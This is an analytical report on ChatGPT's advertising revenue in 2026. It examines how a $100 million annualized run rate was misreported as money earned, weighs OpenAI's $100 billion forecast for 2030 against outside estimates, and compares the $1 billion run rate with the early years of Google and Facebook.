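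Later results were less encouraging for some buyers. In MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing*, an advertiser whose campaign ran in June said that the clicks came from legitimate addresses but that nobody seemed interested enough to buy. EMARKETER was right in March that the ads were unproven, and a handful of campaigns was too few to show whether they worked.

### How a yearly pace became money earned

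The claim that OpenAI had already earned $100 million arose through small changes in wording. Reuters used "annualized" in its first sentence. On 9 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) wrote that the pilot had "generated $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under two months". A reader who doesn't know the term "annual recurring revenue" could easily take this for two months' income.

Futurism, citing Axios, kept the phrase "annual recurring revenue" but treated the amount as money already received, calling it "a handsome chunk of change" for a program that had begun in February. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua then cited Futurism in an article titled *OpenAI claims to have already earned $100 million from advertising on ChatGPT*. OpenAI had not claimed this in its March statements. In late April, Marketing Brew wrote that the pilot had "amassed" the annualized revenue, a word that suits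 a running total better than an annual rate.

Axios dropped the qualifier altogether in May, when it wrote that OpenAI had "banked" the money and gave Reuters as its source.

At the announced pace, the ads could have earned at most about $12 million by 26 March. Advertisers' accounts also rule out earnings of $100 million by then. The 600 advertisers would have had to spend an average of $167,000 each in just over six weeks, most of the $200,000 minimum. But the advertiser in Digiday's report had spent 1% of its commitment after four weeks, and an Adthena client had spent 3% of a $250,000 budget after several weeks.

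The mistake badly distorts any judgment of how fast OpenAI's ad business was growing, but it barely affects the comparison with Google. Even $100 million in 45 days would be an annual pace of less than 0.3% of Google's 2025 ad revenue.

### Where the readings conflict

The Daily Upside and Reuters mostly addressed different questions. ChatGPT's ad business was tiny in March, and it had grown quickly from nothing. The effect on OpenAI's losses is a third question, and none of the coverage that stressed the fast growth claimed that $100 million would reduce them much.

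Reuters' "robust early demand" and EMARKETER's doubts conflict less than they seem to, since EMARKETER also wrote that the revenue suggested growing interest among advertisers. Nobody could tell from the March figure whether those advertisers would keep paying once they could measure results, because many had barely begun to spend their first budgets. Only the claim that OpenAI had already earned $100 million from advertising contradicts the rest of the evidence.

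Google's dominance also means that a lot of advertising money could move elsewhere. One percent of its 2025 search ad revenue is $2.2 billion, or 22 times ChatGPT's advertising run rate in March. Axios suggested that some of that money might move because people often tell a chatbot exactly what they want, whereas Google and Meta have to infer part of it. EMARKETER had doubts about the pilot but, according to Axios, expected AI search to grow from 0.7% of US search ad spending to 13.6% in 2029.

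There was little sign that ChatGPT was taking advertising money from Google, and OpenAI was not yet asking advertisers for that money. In Digiday's *‘Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place’*, an agency executive recalls a contact at OpenAI saying not to take money from search budgets. OpenAI wanted money that companies had set aside for tests. According to Digiday, this was because OpenAI had only just begun to track what people did after clicking, so it would have done badly in a direct comparison with Google.

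David Dweck, president of the agency Go Fish Digital, said clients preparing to advertise on ChatGPT were taking the money from their budgets for programmatic display, the ads that software buys across many websites. If that continued, publishers would lose more than Google's search business would.

Google's search ad revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 17% the quarter before. ChatGPT's ad sales were far too small to affect Google's total, so this growth does not rule out a later shift in ad spending away from Google. EMARKETER's forecast does not establish such a shift either, because its AI search category includes Google's and Microsoft's own products. Advertisers could move a great deal of money into AI search and still be paying Google.

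## April to July 2026: OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030

OpenAI's advertising forecast for investors became public on 9 April 2026, two weeks after the company announced the $100 million run rate. OpenAI expected $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026), which cited a source familiar with the investor presentations. The company assumed that 2.75 billion people a week would use its products by 2030, about three times as many as in March.

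| Year | Forecast ad revenue, $ billion | Increase on the year before, $ billion | Multiple of the year before | Share of Google's 2025 ad revenue | Share of Meta's 2025 ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5 | – | – | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 2027 | 11 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| 2028 | 25 | 14 | 2.3 | 8.5% | 13% |
| 2029 | 53 | 28 | 2.1 | 18% | 27% |
| 2030 | 100 | 47 | 1.9 | 34% | 51% |

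The 2030 forecast is 40 times the 2026 figure and 1,000 times the March run rate. It is about a third of what Google earned from ads in 2025 and half of what Meta earned, but both companies will probably be much larger by 2030. If Google's ad revenue keeps growing by 11% a year, it will reach almost $500 billion in 2030, about five times OpenAI's forecast.

To meet the forecast, OpenAI would have to add $47 billion of ad revenue in 2030, more than Google ($30.1 billion) or Meta ($35.5 billion) added in 2025. It would also pass $100 billion four years after its first ad. Meta took 17 years, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business*, or 14, according to *OpenAI’s ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets* in the newsletter cafetechinenglish. The first count probably starts with Facebook's launch in 2004 and the second with its ad platform in 2007.

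Even the first-year target of $2.5 billion by the end of December was ambitious. ChatGPT's ads had earned at most about $12 million by 26 March, so they had to average $8.9 million a day over the remaining 280 days, an annual pace of $3.2 billion. If sales climbed in a straight line over that period, the run rate would have to reach about $6.4 billion by the end of December, compared with $1 billion in August.

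Ghaffary reported that OpenAI forecast more than $280 billion in total revenue for 2030. Ads would provide about 36% of that, up from 0.4% in March 2026. OpenAI's total revenue target for 2026 was $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026). On these figures, OpenAI's revenue from everything except ads would grow about 6.5 times in four years.

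### One forecast under several names

The Information reported slightly different numbers from OpenAI's forecasts: $2.4 billion in 2026 and $102 billion in 2030. On 14 April the bank Barclays published a model with the same two figures, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT targets Google's $224bn search ad business with $102bn bet* (2026). Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* credits parts of the same model to two research firms, EMARKETER and Enders Analysis.

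The $102 billion forecasts that appear under several firms' names are probably all OpenAI's own. The Barclays model has ad revenue per user of $3.50 in 2026, $12 in 2027 and $60 in 2030. Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030*, had listed almost identical figures four days earlier and described them as OpenAI's internal projections. So the repeated figure is not good evidence that anyone outside OpenAI reached it independently. EMARKETER's own forecast is far lower.

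OpenAI had an incentive to forecast optimistically because it was seeking investment and considering a stock market listing. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, advised the company to stop giving investors revenue forecasts as far out as 2030. He thought even the $2.4 billion forecast for 2026 seemed ambitious.

### Revenue per user

Divided among 2.75 billion weekly users, $100 billion is about $36 each. Meta earned about $55 of ad revenue per user in 2025, but it counts the people who use its apps on an average day. ChatGPT's weekly count includes people who use it only once a week, so OpenAI's target would be more than $36 per daily user.

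At Meta's $55 per daily user, OpenAI would need 1.8 billion daily users to earn $100 billion, or 66% of its 2.75 billion weekly users. If a smaller share used ChatGPT on a typical day, OpenAI would have to earn more per daily user than Meta did in 2025. If half did, it would need $73 per daily user.

The $60 in OpenAI's projections is counted a third way, as revenue per person eligible to see ads. PPC Land puts the number of eligible people at 0.7 billion in 2026 and 1.7 billion in 2030, and 1.7 billion times $60 is $102 billion. Mobile Dev Memo's *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?* treats the $60 as an average for all users worldwide. That can't be right if there are 2.75 billion users, because the total would be $165 billion instead of the forecast $100 billion.

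OpenAI expected most of the growth to come from earning more per user, with revenue per eligible user rising 17-fold between 2026 and 2030 while the number of eligible users rises about 2.4-fold.

### What a thousandfold increase requires

Showing ads in more countries is probably the easiest step. Mobile Dev Memo roughly estimated that ads for all of ChatGPT's free users worldwide would bring in just over $1 billion a year, ten times the March pace. Tripling the number of users would raise that to about $3 billion, or less if most of the new users live in countries where advertisers pay less. Mobile Dev Memo assumes that only 10% of users in 2030 will be in the United States and Canada. To get from $3 billion to $100 billion, OpenAI would still need roughly 33 times as much revenue per user, from more ads, higher ad prices or both.

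In the Barclays version, each user sends four messages a day in every year, while ad revenue per message rises from $0.002 to $0.041. At the pilot's launch price of $60 per thousand impressions, one ad brings in $0.06, so earning $0.041 per message would require about two ads for every three messages. By mid-April some ads cost $25 per thousand, and at that price OpenAI would need about five ads for every three messages, even though many messages are about homework, computer code or health, where it would show few ads or none. Martin Grosse, who runs search advertising at a German agency, asked on LinkedIn whether OpenAI was planning "a wall of ads".

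The target looks easier to reach if OpenAI charges for results. At a hypothetical $3 per click, it would need one paid click for every 73 messages. Mobile Dev Memo expects most of the growth to come from conversion optimization, in which software learns to show each ad to the users most likely to buy. Advertisers will pay more per impression if more of those impressions lead to sales, and Meta and Google built much of their businesses this way. ChatGPT's ad system was still primitive in April, so it had a lot of room to improve. But Mobile Dev Memo also warns that showing more ads could drive users away, and the forecast depends on the number of users too.

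The $0.041 OpenAI needs per message is 96% of what Google earned per search in 2025. Steven Plimmer, a digital marketer, objected that ChatGPT could come that close only if Google failed to raise its own revenue per search. The objection is weak, because OpenAI needs the same amount per message regardless of what Google earns. The difference between a message and a search matters more. Somebody choosing a tent may send ChatGPT ten messages and buy one tent, so that sale has to bring in enough ad revenue for all ten.

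The average daily user's time in ChatGPT fell from 25.2 minutes to 20.6 between 2 March and 11 May, according to data Digiday cited from Apptopia, which tracks app use. Apptopia did not establish that ads were the cause. Minutes are only a rough guide to how many messages people send, but if they send fewer than four a day, OpenAI has to earn more from each message to meet its forecast.

OpenAI also expected many more of its paying customers to see ads. The Information reported that OpenAI forecast a roughly 36-fold increase in subscribers to the ad-supported Go plan in 2026, to 112 million. Subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan would fall by 80% to about 9 million, with tens of millions of people downgrading. An American who moves from Plus to Go pays $144 less a year. That is more than twice the $60 in ad revenue that OpenAI hoped to earn per user in 2030, so the strategy makes financial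 sense only if Go also attracts many people who were paying nothing.

### Self-serve buying and small advertisers

OpenAI would have needed an average of $167 million from each of the 600 advertisers it had in March to earn $100 billion. Ten million advertisers spending $10,000 each would produce the same amount. Google and Meta have millions of small customers, too many to serve through sales teams, spreadsheets and signed orders.

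On 5 May OpenAI opened a test version of its self-serve system, Ads Manager, to all US businesses. A business could now register, set up a campaign and adjust it while it ran. Axios reported that large agencies such as WPP and Publicis and advertising technology firms including Criteo and Adobe could also use the system. The end of the $50,000 minimum also allowed small companies that could not have met it to advertise on ChatGPT.

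Within about a month, OpenAI had added daily budget limits, targeting by ZIP code and tools for finding likely buyers, according to PPC Land's *EMARKETER says US AI ad spend hits $68bn by 2030* (2026). These features matter more to a small business than to Ford or Target. A dry cleaner in Cleveland gains nothing from an ad shown in Phoenix, and probably can't afford thousands of impressions before finding out whether they bring in customers.

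OpenAI told some advertising technology firms that local businesses such as car washes and dry cleaners were a priority, The Information reported. OpenAI was also introducing ads that prompt users to book an appointment or fill in a contact form. These ads put it in direct competition with Meta.

It is hard to tell how quickly the small advertisers joined. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had thousands of advertisers by late June. The data firm Sensor Tower counted only about 300 in April and just over 820 in July, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s ad inventory expands, attracts big brands despite basic ad tools*. Its April count is half the number OpenAI gave in March, so it presumably misses many advertisers, and small local campaigns would be the easiest to miss. Sensor Tower also found that mobile app users saw about twice as many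 ads per hour in July as in April.

More bidders should eventually push prices up, but OpenAI was also adding ad space, which EMARKETER expects to keep prices low.

### Forecasts from outside OpenAI

EMARKETER's forecast, published on 4 June, covers only the United States and divides AI advertising into three types. The dollar amounts below are based partly on percentages in EMARKETER's *The AI advertising race isn't playing out as expected for marketers*.

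| US spending on AI advertising, $ billion | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search ads beside AI-written summaries | 26 | 40 |
| Ads inside search engines' AI conversations, such as Google's AI Mode | about 5 | about 23 |
| Ads inside chatbots such as ChatGPT | under 1 | 5.4 |
| Total | 32 | 68 |

Most of the first row is Google's existing search business. EMARKETER counts the ads on any Google results page with an AI summary as AI advertising, even if the advertiser bought them in the usual way. The firm's forecast from a year earlier must have used a narrower definition, because it put US spending on AI search ads at just over $1 billion for 2025 and nearly $26 billion for 2029, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-driven search ad spending set to surge to $26 billion by 2029* (2025).

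The third row covers the market in which ChatGPT competes. Nate Elliott, who wrote the forecast, said OpenAI expected about $50 billion of its 2030 ad revenue to come from the United States, roughly ten times what he expected all chatbots to earn there. EMARKETER's headline, *ChatGPT ad revenues may fall 90% short of OpenAI’s 2030 target*, does not specify that the 90% gap is between the forecast $5.4 billion and the $50 billion US share. Against the worldwide $100 billion, the gap would be 95%, but Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI’s ad strategy faces a major reality check* notes that EMARKETER did not forecast OpenAI's worldwide revenue.

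Elliott gives three reasons for the low figure: chatbots have room for fewer ads than search engines, prices will fall to about $15 per thousand impressions by 2030, and most people will use AI through Google. At $15 per thousand, $5.4 billion pays for about 360 billion ads a year, or three a day for every person in the United States. OpenAI's $50 billion would require 27 ads a day per person at that price, and almost seven at $60 per thousand. If the price falls to $15, OpenAI's forecast looks close to impossible.

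The price had already dropped as low as $25 by mid-April 2026, but advertisers could barely measure results then, so it is a poor guide to what a working ad system could charge four years later. Much of the disagreement between EMARKETER and OpenAI depends on that later price. Elliott's third reason has better evidence so far. He says that people have been spending more time on Google since ChatGPT appeared, and that regular AI users are more likely than average to search there several times a day.

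WPP Media's worldwide forecast is more favorable to OpenAI. The company expects AI search to grow from 1.9% of search ad revenue in 2026 to 39.2% in 2031, according to Digiday's *WPP forecasts AI search ads to become fastest growing channel in advertising*. Digiday puts AI search revenue in 2026 at $301 million, but 1.9% of Google's search ad revenue alone would be over $4 billion. The figure is more likely $301 billion for the whole search market. In that case, AI search would be worth about $118 billion in 2031 even if search advertising did not grow. OpenAI could reach $100 billion in such a market, but it would probably have to take most of it while competing with Google.

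Financial analysts disagreed almost as widely. In January, before ChatGPT had shown any ads, Mark Mahaney of the investment bank Evercore ISI estimated that ads could bring in $25 billion a year by 2030 if OpenAI expanded them, Zakomoldina reported. OpenAI forecasts that it will reach that amount in 2028.

New Street Research, which advises investors, was much more optimistic. In July, the last of its scenarios for OpenAI's ads had revenue passing $100 billion in less than four years, according to MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026). MediaPost called this "remarkably bullish". Because this was one scenario among several, it supports OpenAI's forecast less than a single best estimate of $100 billion would.

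### The targets OpenAI missed

Less than three weeks after the ad forecast became public, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been missing internal targets. ChatGPT had not reached 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had been winning business from programmers and companies, and too many ChatGPT subscribers were cancelling. Friar, the chief financial officer, had reportedly told colleagues that OpenAI might struggle to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly.

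Friar and Altman called the report "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", according to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also called it "prime clickbait" and said its business was "firing on all cylinders". In these replies, the company and its executives disputed the supposed disagreement between the two and the picture of a struggling company, but gave no user or sales figure that contradicts the Journal's. Investors seem to have taken the report seriously, since shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which supply OpenAI with computing power, fell more than 7%.

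The sales shortfall is only indirect evidence about advertising, because it came mainly from OpenAI's business with programmers and companies, and ads were too new to have caused it. But it made OpenAI's $30 billion revenue target for 2026 harder to reach. First-quarter revenue was $5.7 billion, 19% of the target, so the other three quarters had to average $8.1 billion, 42% more than the first.

The missed user target matters because the ad forecast depends partly on user growth. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's goal of 2.75 billion by the end of 2030 requires growth of about 26% a year. By August the number was above 1 billion, according to OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, so the company reached its 2025 target up to eight months late. A similar delay in 2030 would matter less than a failure to raise revenue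 per user, because OpenAI expects much less of the growth in ad revenue to come from user numbers.

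## August and September 2026: the $1 billion run rate and the early years of Google and Facebook

On 31 August 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT advertising had reached a $1 billion annualized run rate, ten times the March figure. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), this happened less than 200 days after the ads launched. The announcement came 203 days after the first ads, so advertising must have reached that rate by 27 August.

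The company now had tens of thousands of advertisers, compared with about 600 in March. If there were only 20,000, the fewest that phrase allows, they spent an average of $50,000 a year each, down from $167,000 in March. So the growth came from adding customers, most of them much smaller than Target or Ford. OpenAI said that it now charged for clicks or results instead of impressions in most campaigns. It also gave advertisers free credits to spend on ChatGPT but did not count the credits in the $1 billion, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*.

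As in March, OpenAI did not publish the revenue behind the run rate. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) describes it as a month's revenue multiplied by 12, which puts that month's revenue at about $83 million. But Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Dugan, the former Meta executive who leads its ad sales, gave a monthly number, so the $83 million may simply be $1 billion divided by 12.

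When sales are growing this fast, the run rate depends on the period OpenAI annualized. A tenfold rise in five months is about 58% a month, and with that growth, a run rate based on a whole month is about 20% lower than one based on the month's last day. If OpenAI annualized all of August, its run rate by the end of the month was already about $1.25 billion. If it annualized only the last day or two, August sales were closer to $67 million than to $83 million, which is a twelfth of $1 billion.

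Digiday's estimate that OpenAI had booked about $330 million from ads in the first eight months of the year is probably too high. The ads had run for less than seven months, and the estimate assumes that the run rate climbed steadily from zero, which would have put it well above $200 million in late March, when it was actually $100 million. If the run rate rose from the March figure by the same amount each day, the total would be about $250 million. If it rose by the same percentage each day, the total would be about $180 million.

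Counts of the countries with ChatGPT ads differ mostly because they describe different dates. Dugan wrote that the ads ran only in the United States when he joined in early April. By 11 August OpenAI had added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and PPC Land (2026) counted nine countries in mid-August. Another 31 European markets followed within days. On 31 August Dugan gave the total as 40 and OpenAI gave it as "over 40". Rijo reported that OpenAI listed 63 by 24 September. When OpenAI announced the $1 billion run rate, ads had been running in most of the 40 countries for only a few weeks, and the United States probably still provided most of the revenue.

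### The new ratios

The table compares ChatGPT's run rate with the incumbents' advertising revenue in 2025 and with their second quarter of 2026 multiplied by four.

| Compared with | Amount, $ billion | $1 billion as a share | Time to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ad revenue in 2025 | 294.7 | 0.34% | 30 hours |
| Meta's ad revenue in 2025 | 196.2 | 0.51% | 45 hours |
| Google's ad revenue, second quarter of 2026 × 4 | 326.5 | 0.31% | 27 hours |
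| Meta's ad revenue, second quarter of 2026 × 4 | 237.5 | 0.42% | 37 hours |

For the March run rate, Google's time had been three hours.

ChatGPT was still falling further behind Google in dollars, but more slowly than before. Google's annualized ad revenue rose by $41 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, or about $17 billion every five months. ChatGPT's rose by $0.9 billion in the five months to August, so Google was adding about 19 times as much, down from 37 times during the pilot's first 45 days.

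ChatGPT's ads were earning about $1 a year for each of its more than 1 billion weekly users, up from 11 cents. Meta's second-quarter pace was about $66 a year per daily user. The August run rate for ChatGPT's ads was 4% of the $25 billion in annualized revenue reported for OpenAI in February. A year of ads at that pace would cover about 24 days of cash burn at the company's first-quarter rate.

More frequent ads explain part of the tenfold rise. Sensor Tower estimated that Americans using ChatGPT's mobile app saw about 2.6 times as many ads per hour in August as in April, PPC Land reported. Ad prices had fallen since the launch, so the extra ads can't explain the whole rise. Some of the rest probably came in April itself, when OpenAI began to spend advertisers' budgets at a reasonable speed.

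### Google and Facebook at the same age

Two days after the announcement, John Battelle, a journalist who wrote an early history of Google, estimated that OpenAI would collect $500 million in its first full year of advertising (Battelle, 2026, *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*). He compared this with $169 million for Google after it launched AdWords, its self-service ad system, and $80 million for Facebook after it launched News Feed, the stream of updates from friends, both in today's dollars. By this count, OpenAI's first-year ad revenue would be about three times Google's and more than six times Facebook's.

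The $500 million figure is conservative, because even if ad sales had stopped growing on 31 August, OpenAI would have collected between $510 million and $580 million by the end of December and more than $600 million by the first anniversary of the ads.

Google's figure roughly matches its accounts. Google (2006) reported revenue of $86.4 million for 2001, the first full year of AdWords, and US consumer prices have nearly doubled since then. The total includes fees from websites that licensed Google's search engine, so ad revenue was lower.

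The Facebook figure is harder to defend. Battelle's $80 million is equivalent to roughly $48 million in 2006 dollars, so he seems to have used Facebook's 2006 revenue. But for Google he used the first full year after the launch. Facebook launched News Feed in September 2006, so the same rule would give 2007. Facebook's revenue that year was $153 million, the earliest figure in the revenue table in Facebook (2012), the company's filing for its stock market listing.

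Which launch should count as the start is also debatable. Google sold its first ads in early 2000, through a sales team that charged by the impression, and opened AdWords at the end of that year. According to Facebook (2006), the company made Microsoft the exclusive provider of its banner ads and sponsored links two weeks before News Feed appeared. It did not open its own ad platform until 2007. The table below shows how much the choice matters. It uses approximate inflation adjustments, except for Battelle's own figure for 2006.

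| Year treated as the first | Revenue at the time, $ million | In 2026 dollars, $ million | OpenAI's estimated $500 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2000 (first ads) | 19.1 | 37 | 14 |
| Google, 2001 (first full year of AdWords) | 86.4 | 165 | 3 |
| Facebook, 2006 (Battelle's apparent choice) | about 48 | 80 | 6 |
| Facebook, 2007 (first full year of News Feed) | 153 | 245 | 2 |
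| Facebook, 2008 (first full year of its own ad platform) | 272 | 420 | 1.2 |

The figure for 2000 comes from Publishers Weekly (2005) and again covers all of Google's revenue. OpenAI is ahead in every row, but its lead over Facebook shrinks from sixfold to almost nothing if the count starts with Facebook's own ad platform. Google in 2000 is probably the closest match to ChatGPT's pilot, because OpenAI also began with a sales team and a price per impression. Google took about two years to move from there to self-service and then to charging only for clicks, while OpenAI offered self-service and pricing by the click within three months.

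OpenAI's lead is clearer when measured by the time each company took to reach a $1 billion annual run rate. CNN/Money (2004) reported Google's sales for the first quarter of 2004 as $389.6 million, up 118% on a year earlier. Sales in the first quarter of 2003 were therefore about $179 million, an annual run rate of about $715 million three years after Google's first ads.

Those sales exclude the money Google passed on to partner websites. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004) explains that Google reported these ads net because the partners provided the access to users and Google kept only a small portion of the fees. Google later switched to gross reporting, which raised its 2003 revenue from $961.9 million to $1.466 billion. Its gross run rate was probably close to $1 billion in early 2003. Facebook must have reached that rate around the end of 2009, since its revenue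 was $777 million that year and $1.974 billion the next. So both companies took about three years to do what OpenAI did in less than seven months. Adjusting for inflation shortens Google's time only to about two and a half years.

OpenAI's early lead, though, comes from the size of its audience. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users when its ads began, while Facebook had only about 10 million users when News Feed appeared, according to Fortune (2016). By Battelle's figure, Facebook was earning about $8 per user in today's money, eight times what ChatGPT's ads earned per weekly user in August 2026.

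OpenAI also entered a much larger market. Battelle says companies put less than 5% of their marketing budgets into digital advertising in 2001 and about 6% in 2006, compared with more than 70% now. Google had to persuade many of its first customers to advertise online at all, while OpenAI could sell to businesses that already had online ad budgets, staff to manage them and software to measure the results.

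The same change may make OpenAI's later growth harder. Google and Facebook grew for a decade while advertising money moved online from newspapers and television, but most of it has now moved. According to Battelle, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple take 63% of digital ad spending, and OpenAI would have to win a significant share of it from them.

Battelle also calculated that if OpenAI's ad revenue grew as fast as Google's did in its first five years, it would reach $33 billion in 2030, $67 billion short of OpenAI's $100 billion forecast. Google's revenue rose 71-fold between 2001 and 2005, which would turn $500 million into about $36 billion. Battelle's figure is a little lower, presumably because he adjusted for inflation. At Facebook's pace from 2007 to 2011, OpenAI would reach only $12 billion. These numbers depend heavily on the estimate for the first year, but even $700 million growing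 71-fold would reach only about half of the forecast.

ChatGPT's ads had earned perhaps $180 million to $250 million by the end of August, counting only money received, as Google's and Facebook's annual totals do. That is more than Google's revenue in 2001 and about the same as Facebook's in 2007, with both adjusted to today's dollars.

### Whether the money came from Google and Meta

Google and Meta showed no sign of losing ad revenue in their April to June results. PPC Land (2026) reported that Google's ad revenue rose 14% to $81.6 billion, with Search up 17% to $63.3 billion and YouTube up 13% to $11.1 billion. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) gives the same growth rates for Search and YouTube. Meta's total revenue rose 28% to $60.8 billion. Ads brought in $59.4 billion of this, up 27%, with 14% more impressions at a 12% higher average price. Meta's AI-run ad tools alone had a run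 rate above $75 billion, 75 times that of ChatGPT's whole ad business.

Some of Google's growth was temporary. The football World Cup began in June, and Pichai said search usage reached a record during the tournament. Google's finance chief warned that growth comparisons would become harder from the third quarter, because search growth had started to speed up a year earlier.

But even without the World Cup, these results could not have shown much sign of advertisers moving money to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's ads probably earned between $60 million and $100 million in the second quarter. If every dollar had come from Google, Google's ad growth would have been about a tenth of a percentage point lower. Small losses are also hard to see in an auction, because when an advertiser moves part of its budget elsewhere, another bidder usually takes the space at a slightly lower price. Google's revenue can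 therefore rise strongly in a quarter when some of its customers are spending less.

Sensor Tower's breakdown of advertisers by industry better indicates where diversion might appear. Between April and August, financial services rose from 2% to 13% of US ad spending on ChatGPT, travel from 5% to 11% and software from 13% to 16%. Retail fell from 37% to 21%. PPC Land cautions that a falling share does not show whether retailers' dollar spending rose or fell. It almost certainly rose, because total spending probably grew several times over, and growth of about 80% would have offset retail's smaller share.

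Google named retail, finance and technology among the main sources of its search growth in the second quarter, so the industries starting to advertise on ChatGPT were also spending more on Google. Either they had enough money for both, or the amounts they moved to ChatGPT were too small to noticeably affect Google's growth. The second explanation is likely for finance, since 13% of $1 billion is $130 million a year, less than Google earns from search ads in five hours.

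Advertisers' comments also suggest that most of the money was still experimental. Rajeev Nair of Lifesight, a measurement company that advertises on ChatGPT, told AdExchanger that spending would stay in "test" budgets until the company had about six months of data. Nikhil Khatri of the Indian agency LS Digital also expected brands to experiment before moving money, according to exchange4media's *ChatGPT Ads just hit $1bn run rate* (2026). Some of the test money might otherwise have gone to other newer platforms, such as Reddit or TikTok, which would make them the first to lose money to ChatGPT.

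So far there is no good evidence that ChatGPT took much from any particular competitor. In the spring, the agency president David Dweck said that his clients were taking the money for ChatGPT ads from programmatic display. If many advertisers did the same, Google should have earned less from the ads it places on other companies' websites. Revenue from those ads fell by $51 million in the second quarter, close to the low estimate of what ChatGPT's ads earned. But the decline began long before ChatGPT had ads, and it slowed from 4% to 1% just as ChatGPT's ad sales were taking off, though the World Cup may have helped there too.

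### The 2026 target

EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliott called the announcement "both incredibly impressive and terribly disappointing" (MediaPost, *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*, 2026). He thought reaching a $1 billion run rate only in August made OpenAI's target of $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 "all but impossible".

EMARKETER itself was more hopeful. Its headline put the target "within closer reach", and the article suggested that holiday spending might help. But the arithmetic supports Elliott. OpenAI needed about $570 million a month for the rest of the year, nearly seven times its August pace. Digiday calculated that the run rate would have to climb to roughly $12 billion by the end of December. Holiday shopping adds far less than that to an ad business. Google's ad revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was only 16% above the average of the year's first three quarters.

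OpenAI set the target before it had much sales data, so missing it is a poor measure of the business. Elliott accepted that the company had built its ad sales with "amazing speed", and even a quarter of the target would put OpenAI's first year far ahead of Google's.

AdExchanger mistakenly presented EMARKETER's forecast of $5.41 billion for all US chatbot advertising in 2030 as an estimate of OpenAI's own ad revenue.

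### Weak results and high prices

In the days before the announcement, several agencies complained on LinkedIn that ChatGPT's ads were not working. Peter Jaffray of the Canadian agency Choice OMG told MediaPost that a small campaign in Ontario and Alberta had produced no interested buyers. About 0.6% of the people who saw the ads clicked, compared with the 2% he would expect from search ads.

A small campaign that finds no buyers is weak evidence that its ads work worse than others. If one click in 50 leads to an inquiry on average, a campaign with 100 clicks will still produce no inquiries about 13% of the time.

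Evan Engler, who buys search ads at the agency Common Thread Collective, disagreed. He said OpenAI's new automated bidding had improved ChatGPT ads enough to compete with Meta and Google, and that ChatGPT now had the highest click rate of the three. One client's click rate had risen 108% on the first day, while its price per thousand impressions fell 17% and its cost per click was 19% below normal.

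These numbers are inconsistent. If impressions cost 17% less and people click on them 2.08 times as often, each click should cost 60% less, because 0.83 ÷ 2.08 is 0.40. Engler may have measured the changes against different baselines. The test also lasted only one day, and he acknowledged that the difference in spending made the three channels hard to compare.

Jaffray replied with a question about attribution, the problem of deciding which ad deserves credit for a sale. Somebody might see an ad in ChatGPT, ask a follow-up question, and three days later search for the brand on Google and buy. None of the three companies' reports would clearly show what caused that sale. If advertisers credit the last click, Google gets credit for the sale and probably more of next year's budget. ChatGPT's ads could therefore be working better than they appear, though Jaffray's point applies equally to Engler's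 favorable results. Engler did not answer publicly.

OpenAI offered its own evidence, including an example it chose of an online retailer whose sales were three times its ad spending over 28 days. A retailer can still lose money at that ratio. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for its goods, it makes 90 cents for every dollar of advertising, and so loses 10 cents unless the new customers come back. Some of the buyers might also have bought without seeing an ad.

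Advertisers wanted better ways to check such results. In EMARKETER's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights*, a media buyer complained that she could not see what people were asking when her ads appeared. OpenAI may find this hard to fix, because it has promised users that advertisers won't see their conversations. Other buyers told AdExchanger that the tools felt "rudimentary", but some also valued the chance to reach people close to a purchase.

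In March, The Daily Upside had emphasized Big Tech's dominance. After the announcement, its *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone* acknowledged that ChatGPT's ads could draw money directly from budgets for Google and Meta, but said that advertisers regarded the ads as new, untested and relatively expensive.

The complaint about price was partly out of date in North America. Prices had fallen sharply in the spring, and Jaffray described his ads as inexpensive. In its guide for advertisers, OpenAI recommended starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. At Jaffray's click rate and $3 per click, OpenAI earns $18 per thousand impressions, about what Meta charges.

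In India, where businesses could buy the ads directly from 31 August, the objection was more serious. The median price of a click on Google Search there was ₹18, or about 20 US cents, according to one set of data from more than 100 Indian brands cited by exchange4media. OpenAI's recommended bids are upper limits, and its auction charges the winner only enough to beat the next bidder, so the average click could cost much less than $3. But if an advertiser paid $3, ChatGPT's clicks would have to produce sales about 15 times as often as Google's for the cost per new customer to be the same.

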